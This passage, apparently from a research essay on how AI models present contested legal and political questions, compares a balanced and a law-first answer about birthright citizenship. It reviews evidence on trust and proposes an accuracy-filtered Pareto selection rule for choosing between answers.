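> People disagree about whether a president can end birthright citizenship. Opponents of President Trump's order say that the Fourteenth Amendment covers nearly everyone born in the country, citing English common law and the 1898 ruling in *United States v. Wong Kim Ark*. They add that children shouldn't suffer for their parents' immigration status. Supporters say that the amendment leaves out children whose parents are in the country unlawfully or temporarily, and they note that *Wong Kim Ark* repeatedly mentioned the parents' permanent home in America. They add that automatic citizenship encourages people to break immigration law. The dispute sets equal treatment of everyone born in the country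 against the country's control over who becomes a citizen.

The next answer is about as long, but it gives the settled law first, then the remaining legal dispute, then the policy arguments.

> Almost everyone born in the United States is a citizen at birth, and a president can't change that by executive order. In *Trump v. Barbara*, decided on June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against President Trump's order. Five justices held that the Constitution protects children whose parents are in the country unlawfully or temporarily. Justice Kavanaugh relied only on a federal statute. Trump says Congress could still end birthright citizenship by law. The five justices' reading of the Constitution rules that out, but the other four thought the Constitution leaves room for more exceptions. Whether birthright citizenship is good policy is a separate question. Supporters say it treats everyone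 born in the country equally, whatever their parents did. Critics say it encourages unlawful immigration and that citizenship should depend on lasting ties.

The balanced answer describes both sides' arguments correctly, but a pregnant woman on a temporary visa couldn't tell from it whether her child would be a citizen. Stating the ruling at the start would solve most of this problem, but the answer would no longer be balanced throughout.

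The law-first answer also has weak points. Farley (2026), in *Trump's Dubious Claim that Birthright Citizenship Could Still Be Overturned with Legislation*, reports that experts in constitutional and immigration law disagree with Trump about what Congress can do. The answer leaves the experts out because the justices' votes are better evidence of what the Court would do, but someone could fairly object that this makes Trump's claim look stronger than most lawyers think it is. The answer also skips the legal arguments. For example, *Wong Kim Ark* repeatedly mentions the parents' domicile, but Bomboy quotes Chief Justice Roberts's reply that the case's reasoning "cannot be squared with a domicile requirement". A user who asked whether the Court was right would need both points.

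Each feature of the law-first answer has some support, though most of it comes from other kinds of text.

| Feature | Evidence for it | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| Says plainly what the law is | Adjudication corrected beliefs and improved ratings of the news (Pingree, Brossard and McLeod) | That it works when one side has simply lost |
| Opens with what is true instead of "No" | Corrections met less resistance when they confirmed a truth, in the 2026 review of fact-checking | That this holds for legal answers |
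| Says which justices held what | Reframing that included attribution raised trust in both parties (*Can AI Debias the News?*) | The effect of attribution alone, or of naming a court |
| Keeps the dissenters' position in view | Readers approved of answers that included their side (Stray and colleagues) | That a brief mention is enough |
| Gives the policy arguments equal space | Balanced answers did best on most value disputes (Stray and colleagues) | That they still do after an unwelcome statement of the law |

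None of these studies tested the law-first format as a whole, and features that work separately may not work together. Supporters of the order might read the opening as a sign of the model's politics and then distrust the even-handed paragraph at the end. Or the last paragraph might reassure them that the model was reporting the law, not endorsing it. An experiment would have to show people both answers, at random, and ask them what the Court held as well as whether they approve.

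The formula could easily prefer the balanced answer. Imagine that it scores 0.67 with supporters of the order and 0.68 with opponents, while the law-first answer scores 0.58 and 0.74. Both are on the frontier, and the balanced one has the smaller gap. A developer who cares about the law could prevent this by changing the order of the steps. Lawyers from both sides would first remove every answer that misstates the settled law or leaves out the part that the user asked about. If A(x) is the set of answers that pass, the developer would work out the frontier among those alone and choose

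y\* = the y in the frontier of A(x) that minimises |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|.

In this example, the law-first answer would replace the balanced one, and approval among the order's supporters would fall from 0.67 to 0.58 because the new answer tells them what the Court decided. If the user had asked whether the country should keep birthright citizenship, the lawyers would have had little reason to remove an answer that gave only each side's policy arguments, and requiring accuracy might not have lowered approval.
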